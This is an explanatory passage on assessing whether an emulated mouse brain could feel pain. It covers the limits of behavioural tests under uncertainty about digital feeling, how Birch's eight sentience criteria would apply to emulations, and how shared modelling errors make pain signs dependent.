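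The calculation so far assumes that the emulation can feel, as a mouse can. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an accurate emulation can feel anything, and a 50% chance that this one's brain is in the state that accompanies pain in a living mouse. The chance that it is in pain is then 25%. A grimace raises the chance that its brain is in that state to 89%, which raises the chance of pain to 44%. More tests like this could bring the chance of pain closer to 50%, but not above it.

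The limit exists because an accurate copy that feels nothing would grimace as often as one that feels pain. The result is equally likely on Seth's view and on the functionalist's, so it gives neither a reason to change their mind about whether emulations can feel. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, claims that Eon's embodied fly moves digital suffering from philosophy to empirical measurement. Researchers can measure the activity of a model's neurons, but to call that activity suffering, they still need the philosophical assumption that a simulation can suffer.

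A pain test can also raise or lower confidence in the model itself. Suppose living mice with a certain injury usually grimace, but the emulated mouse doesn't, even though its face works. The likely explanations are that it is one of the few mice that wouldn't show pain or that the model is inaccurate. Running more copies won't necessarily show which is right. Ten copies that start from the same saved state, receive the same input and contain no random noise will all do the same thing, so they count as one result.

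### Eight criteria for sentience

Researchers rarely rely on a single test. In a 2021 review for the UK government, Birch and four colleagues assessed whether octopuses, crabs and their relatives are sentient, meaning able to have feelings such as pain. They used eight criteria, shortened in the table. They called the evidence substantial if they had high confidence that a group of animals met at least three criteria, strong if it met at least five, and very strong if it met at least seven. Octopuses met seven and true crabs met five.

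| Criterion | What an emulated mouse would need |
|---|---|
| 1. It has nociceptors | An accurate map of its nerves |
| 2. It has brain regions that combine information from several senses | An accurate map of its brain |
| 3. Its nociceptors connect to those regions | An accurate map of both |
| 4. Painkillers or its own brain chemicals change its responses to harm | A drug model and a receptor map |
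| 5. It trades harm against reward | A competing motive, such as hunger |
| 6. It protects an injury flexibly, for example by tending the wound | A body, or a readout of its motor commands |
| 7. It learns to link harm with a neutral signal, or learns new ways to avoid harm | Plasticity |
| 8. It values a painkiller when injured | A drug model and, in most versions, plasticity |

The scheme was a sensible way to compare living animals, but its totals would be misleading for emulations. A complete map of a mouse's nervous system would meet the first three criteria before anyone ran it, so by the 2021 scale there would be substantial evidence that a stored file is sentient. Birch's team did not need to guard against this, because the crabs they assessed had working nervous systems. For an emulation, the first three criteria are better treated as conditions for taking the other five seriously.

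Some criteria also overlap. An animal can't have connections from its nociceptors without having nociceptors. If an injured rat learns to press a lever for a painkiller, it meets the eighth criterion and has also shown much of the learning that the seventh requires. The overlap matters more in an emulation, where one missing part can cause several failures. Without plasticity, an emulated mouse will fail the seventh criterion and most versions of the eighth, but these failures aren't independent evidence against pain because they have the same cause.

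### When two signs count as one

If two tests were independent and a positive result on each multiplied the odds of pain by 8, two positive results would multiply the odds by 64, raising a 10% chance of pain to 88%. In an emulation, the tests are often not independent, because one choice by the modeller can affect many signs of pain.

The strength of the synapses is one such choice. Suppose a mouse model has one scaling factor for all its synapses, like Shiu's fly model, and there is an 8% chance the modeller set it too high. If it is too high, the motor neurons fire so readily that the mouse squints and lifts its paw without being in pain. Each sign still has a false-alarm rate of 10% overall, but most of the false alarms come from the same error. Both signs appear in about 8% of mice that are not in pain, instead of the 1% we would expect if the signs were independent. Both appear in about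 64% of mice that are in pain, so together they multiply the odds of pain by 64/8, or 8, the same as the grimace alone.

Two signs can also share a pathway. Flinching and early licking after a formalin injection depend on the same nociceptors and the same part of the spinal cord, and decerebrate rats show both. If an emulation gets that part of the cord wrong, both signs will probably be wrong.

Experiments on living animals can help researchers choose pain signs that rely less on the same circuits. For example, cingulate damage affected avoidance of the formalin room but not grimacing. If an emulated mouse both grimaces and avoids the room, that is stronger evidence than if it flinches and licks, because a fault in one circuit is less likely to explain both signs.

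Researchers can also check an emulation directly for shared errors. They can raise or lower the synapse strength by 10%, vary any other number the modeller had to guess, and repeat the tests in an injured copy and an uninjured one. If grimacing and avoidance appear and disappear together as one guessed number changes, they should count as one sign. If the uninjured copies also start to grimace, the researchers should disregard the grimace.
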